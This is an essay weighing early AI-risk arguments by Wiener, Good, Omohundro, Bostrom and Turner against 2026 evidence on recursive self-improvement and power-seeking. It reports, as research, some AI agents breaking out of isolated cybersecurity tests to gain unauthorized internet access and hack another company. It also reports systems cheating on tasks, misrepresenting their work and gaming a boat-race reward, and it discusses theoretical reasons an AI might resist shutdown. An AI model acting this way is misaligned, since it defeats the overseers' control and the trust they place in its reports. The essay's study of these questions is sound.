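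Wiener then argued that machines often work faster than we can follow, so an off switch may not help, because we may not learn that something is wrong until the damage is done. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but he can't stand because he can't sense from them what position he is in. Wiener concluded that if we can't step in once a machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

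One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy the country.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

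Most of this is compatible with Wiener's warning. His bottle factory has no will either, yet it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel's subsidiary intentions could even make the problem worse, because a machine told to make as many bottles as possible might infer that it should buy up all the available glass, although nobody had specified that.

| Claim | Author | Status |
|---|---|---|
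| A machine can learn to beat its programmer at a game | Wiener | Upheld |
| Machines will play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | Wiener's friends (he declined to predict) | Upheld |
| A machine can pursue the wrong purpose and do harm before we can stop it | Wiener | Upheld on a small scale, untested for disasters |
| Complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together | Wiener | Untested |
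| A machine's intentions are all specified by its programmer or derived from what he specified | Samuel | Refuted for systems that learn, on the ordinary reading |

The chess forecast came true in 1983, near the end of its range, when a computer called Belle earned a US master rating. The third claim combines two ideas, each with a modern example. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored well without finishing the race. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. These cases support the mechanism Wiener described, but not a forecast of catastrophe, because neither involved anything like a superhuman machine.

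Samuel's claim depends on what "specified" means. A trained network follows from its code and data, so in that sense people put in everything that comes out. But nobody at OpenAI specified that the boat should go in circles.

Samuel didn't change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a reasonable judgment about the computers of the 1960s and 1970s, but those computers hardly tested a warning about machines too fast and capable for us to interrupt.

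In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Choosing the wrong purpose for a machine is surely one of those. The two men disagreed more about how much damage a human mistake could do through a machine than about how machines work.

Later writers on AI risk tend to repeat Wiener's sentence about purpose. Stuart Russell, for example, quotes it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The sentence is easy to reuse because it doesn't depend on anything Wiener believed about the computers of 1960.

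### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is so high that a machine that beat every mathematician but planned badly would not meet it.

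I. J. Good's famous argument is two sentences long. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could do it better than people can. If people had designed that machine, it could therefore design one better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

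The paper also contains many claims that people rarely quote.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion | Untested |
| It is more probable than not that someone will build one in the twentieth century | It didn't happen |
| It will probably use a very large artificial neural network | Untested as worded, but today's strongest systems do |
| It will learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement | The same |
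| Its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters | Dropped |
| Large computers will surely reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980 | Refuted on the date |
| A machine as clever as a person could become ultraintelligent at double the cost | Untested |
| The brain stores meanings and memories in overlapping "subassemblies" of neurons | Dropped from work on AI risk |
| Human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early | Untested, and Good later doubted it |

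Good said only that his twentieth-century forecast was more likely than not to come true, so a single miss doesn't show that his odds were wrong. Suppose he meant 60%, and a more cautious colleague would have said 10%. The colleague would have given a 90% chance to what happened and Good 40%, so the evidence favours the colleague by a factor of only 2.25. Good's forecast about computer speed is easier to mark wrong, because he wrote "surely". The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles a second.

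Good spent far more space on the brain than on the intelligence explosion. Judging by the paper's table of contents, the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value is about four pages long, and the section on subassemblies is about twenty. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a group of neurons that fire together, called a cell assembly, can represent an idea. Good added that assemblies share smaller groups, called subassemblies, so activating a few of them could bring back a whole memory. He hoped this theory would contribute to psychology even if nobody ever built an ultraintelligent machine with a neural network.

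Good would look remarkably farsighted if we judged the paper only by what it says about neural networks, reinforcement and skill with language. But in the same pages, he used the same way of reasoning to suggest radio transmitters. He thought a machine would need an enormous number of connections, and he was guessing how engineers might supply them.

The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good later reversed this. In 1998, at 82, Good wrote a short autobiography in the third person for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there. In it, he said he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep us from stopping the machines from taking over. Barrat got the document from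 Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton.

Barrat points out that people who quote the famous paragraph almost always leave out the opening sentence, and often the condition about docility too. Readers then don't learn that Good wanted the machine built soon, and if the condition is also missing, they may think he expected it to be safe. Neither version of the survival claim has been tested. We have survived six decades without such a machine, but Good never said how soon it had to be built.

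### The missing premise

Good's argument shows at most that each machine could design a better one. It doesn't establish how much better, or how long the design would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first.

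A simple equation shows what the argument needs:

dI/dt = k × I^r

*I* is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, *k* is a positive constant, and *r* measures how strongly intelligence helps to produce more of itself. If *r* is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, intelligence keeps increasing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The table starts all three cases at *I* = 1 with growth of 10% a year.

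| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |

With *r* at 1.5, the equation reaches infinity in year 20. Nothing physical does that, so *r* would have to fall eventually, but a great deal could happen first. In the first five years, a measurement error of 10% could hide the difference between the three cases, so rapid progress so far is compatible with all of them.

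Good didn't state any premise about *r*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses it in different terms. Bostrom wrote that the rate at which intelligence improves equals the "optimization power" applied to improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further. If optimization power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, *r* is 1. *r* is below 1 if each improvement makes the next one harder, and above 1 if each makes the next one easier.

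Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take minutes to a few years than decades or centuries. This claim is untested, because it concerns what happens after machines reach roughly human level. People also disagree about what counts as human level, so they may disagree about when the step begins.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the growth assumption, arguing that defenders of very fast self-improvement haven't given enough evidence for it. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. He also points to fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

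The last point is weaker than the others because it depends on the units. Chess ratings are built so that each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, which makes a steady rise in rating an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Likewise, if intelligence *I* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and nothing about intelligence determines which of the two to measure. A claim about *r* therefore means little until someone defines *I*. Thorstad's main objection still stands against Good, who gave no evidence about returns.

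### Evidence from 2026

Economists can avoid part of this problem by measuring something with a natural unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system to a given standard. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

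In their basic model, efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along the second route and add the result to the first:

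total = direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → research)

This total corresponds to *r*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, that 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, and that 1% more capability gives 0.8% faster progress. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows down unless people keep adding researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful, so that 1% more capability gives 1.4% faster progress, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. The total can fall again if, for example, a shortage of computing power for experiments makes more capable AI less useful.

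To apply this to real data, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over a ten-point rise, that compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, short of the 4 times required. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be off. They think the figure has been rising lately and don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

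Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more worried. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They ask what would happen once AI did all the research, and they rely on a quantity called the returns to research effort. It is also written *r*, but it isn't the exponent in the growth equation. Economists often write

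improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where *A* is efficiency, *L* is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort are λ ÷ β. After full automation, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The exponent on *A* then becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ ÷ β is. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, for example, the returns are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

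Chan and colleagues cite estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. These results are compatible with the 9% estimate because one concerns research that people still largely direct and the other concerns research with no people in it.

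Chan and colleagues take the obstacles to an explosion seriously. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce one if the computing power that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether it does. Training runs can take three months or more. Some tasks may prove hard to automate, and there are no good data on which. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting closer.

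Chan and colleagues collect some measurements that AI companies have published. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures show that AI does much more of the work than before, but not how much faster the work goes. If AI writes 80% of the code but researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, progress may hardly speed up. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

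*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related criticism, that current evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop but don't identify how much improvements in AI speed up later AI development. It also argues that improvement becomes self-amplifying when the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, not at any particular level of intelligence. If so, Good was wrong to tie an intelligence explosion to a machine that surpasses people at everything, since the explosion could begin before such a machine existed or fail to begin after one did.

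The evidence in 2026 makes Good's conclusion more plausible than it was in 1965, when no computer could do research on computers. But he was still wrong to claim it would follow "unquestionably", because the conclusion depends on returns that researchers are only now trying to measure.

### Different goals and similar means

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives a reason to worry even about machines with harmless goals. He considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and to protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if someone changed it. Omohundro concluded that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show such tendencies unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

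Bostrom named this idea "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and stated it more cautiously. He argued that some means, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He paired this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might devote itself to making paperclips.

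The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so observing a few AI systems can't settle it. Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognize moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and a being could have plenty of that without caring about morality. This seems right given his definition, but it leaves open which goals people will give to machines. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human feedback, so the models' goals will not be a random draw from all possible goals.

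Omohundro's claim about "any design" is too strong. The argument works for a robot that cares about future games, understands that people can switch it off and plans ahead. A program that picks the best move in the current position has no preference about whether there will be another game, however well it plays. The more cautious version of the claim has a partial proof.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

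Alexander Turner and four co-authors published the proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example of how it works, a robot can either shut itself down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it must choose one and stay. Shutdown and the three rooms each have a different reward, say 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. The robot maximizes its long-run reward, so the extra step through the corridor makes almost no difference.

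There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best choice is to enter the corridor. So the robot avoids shutdown in 75% of the assignments, although none of them includes a reward for survival itself. With *n* rooms, the share is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

Turner and colleagues define power roughly as how well an agent could do from its position, on average, across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot in the corridor can expect its best room to be worth 0.75, while a robot that has shut down can expect 0.5, so being in the corridor gives a robot more power. Their theorem covers environments where one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, and usually more. In these environments, for every set of rewards, at least half of the ways of reassigning them favour the choice with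 more options.

The theorem applies only if the environment has a finite set of states with the right kind of symmetry, and the agent can see which state it is in and chooses perfectly. "Most goals" means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards, which needn't be the goals that training produces. In the example, an engineer who wanted a robot that shuts down could choose one of the 6 assignments. Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that training a system with rewards doesn't generally make it pursue reward. If he is right, we can't assume that a trained system will behave like the perfect agent in his theorem.

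J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list of means more broadly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random and asked which choices that would make more likely. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that give it more options later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and gathering resources. He concluded that the biases support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

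A defender of Bostrom can reply that random desires are a poor model of the goals people will give machines. If a company tells an AI agent to increase sales over the next year, money, computing power and not being switched off will all help. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim less general, because the claim now rests on what companies want rather than on what nearly all goals have in common. Thorstad has also criticized the formal results in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), and the dispute is now mostly about whether the theorems' conditions hold for systems that anyone is likely to build.

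Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In one incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation gained unauthorized internet access and broke into another company's systems. This fits Omohundro's argument, since the agents acquired access that nobody had given them. But training that rewards passing tests could also teach a system to cheat on them without giving it a general tendency to seek resources. The incident is good evidence for Wiener's more modest point that a machine may pursue a purpose we didn't intend.

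The cautious version of instrumental convergence is upheld in simple models and untested for the superintelligent machines it was meant for.

### Why later authors cite these texts

We have no citation counts over time, coded samples of citing sentences or surveys of reading lists for these texts. So we can't say how common each reason for citing them is, though Bornmann and colleagues could for Kuhn's concepts. But individual examples show that authors use them in quite different ways.

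Some authors engage with Good's argument. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence about the explosion as an example of the view that full automation is enough to cause one, and reply that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it. Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, then treats the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence as an open problem.

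Others cite Good for priority. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the same paragraph to show that people recognized some of the implications of superhuman intelligence in the 1960s. The 1965 paper wasn't the first statement of the idea, though. Its sentence about the intelligence explosion cites earlier work, including Good's own 1951 book review. Good (1962) had also described teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, which he said would cause "an explosive development in science".

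Chan and colleagues write that computer scientists "have long theorized" about AI systems designing better successors, and they give three references without naming anyone in the sentence. They cite no source when they define an intelligence explosion. The phrase seems to be on its way to obliteration by incorporation, at least among people who study the subject.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also changed. Good never defined it precisely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity. Chan and colleagues mean that years of progress take months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Exponential growth could satisfy the first definition if it were fast enough, but never the third. So when an author cites Good to say that an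 intelligence explosion is likely, readers can't tell which claim to check.

People cite Bostrom's book for its conclusions as well as its arguments. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, summarizes the book as arguing that advanced AI may threaten humanity's existence and that governments should regulate or even restrict its development. The recommendation to governments would need much more support than instrumental convergence provides, even if every claim about goals were true.

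A few signs suggest that these texts are used in teaching. A course folder at the University of California, Davis, contains Bynum's essay *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, which praises Wiener's "impressive foresight". The essay covers his social and ethical thought more broadly than the 1960 article, so students who read it may never see Samuel's reply. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group* worked through Bostrom's book in sections, with summaries and page references. People who read a book this way probably know it much better than the average author who cites it, but they chose to join the group, so they are hardly typical readers.

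Some authors may cite Good or Bostrom mainly to show which community they belong to, as Stinchcombe thought sociologists did with Weber, but none of these examples shows that. One could test this by comparing papers on AI and growth from economics journals with papers on the same subject by AI safety researchers. If the safety researchers cited Good far more often while using the same models, his argument probably wouldn't be the reason.

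### Early authors and interested parties

These authors deserve no extra credit for having written so early. Neither Good's date of publication nor his work with Turing is evidence about the value of *r*. If we counted his foresight about neural networks as evidence for the explosion, we would also have to count his forecast for the twentieth century and his radio transmitters as evidence against it. His change of mind in 1998 is no better as evidence, though we can assess his reason for it, that countries competing with each other won't stop, on its merits.

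The same applies to attacks on the authors. Critics sometimes say that warnings about AI come from science fiction fans, or from companies that want their products to seem powerful. Even if that were true of everyone who has cited Good, it wouldn't make *r* smaller than 1. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers and had good reason to want the public calm about them, but whether his reply to Wiener succeeds depends on what he wrote about programs and their instructions.

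Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word for the evidence. Anyone can check Turner's theorem or the arithmetic of the growth equation, so it makes no difference who published them. Outsiders can't check what share of Anthropic's research AI completes, and a company may have reasons to make the number look large or small. Chan and colleagues, three of whom list OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports and letting independent auditors in. Until that happens, we should give the companies' figures less weight than the same figures from an outside auditor, without assuming they are false.
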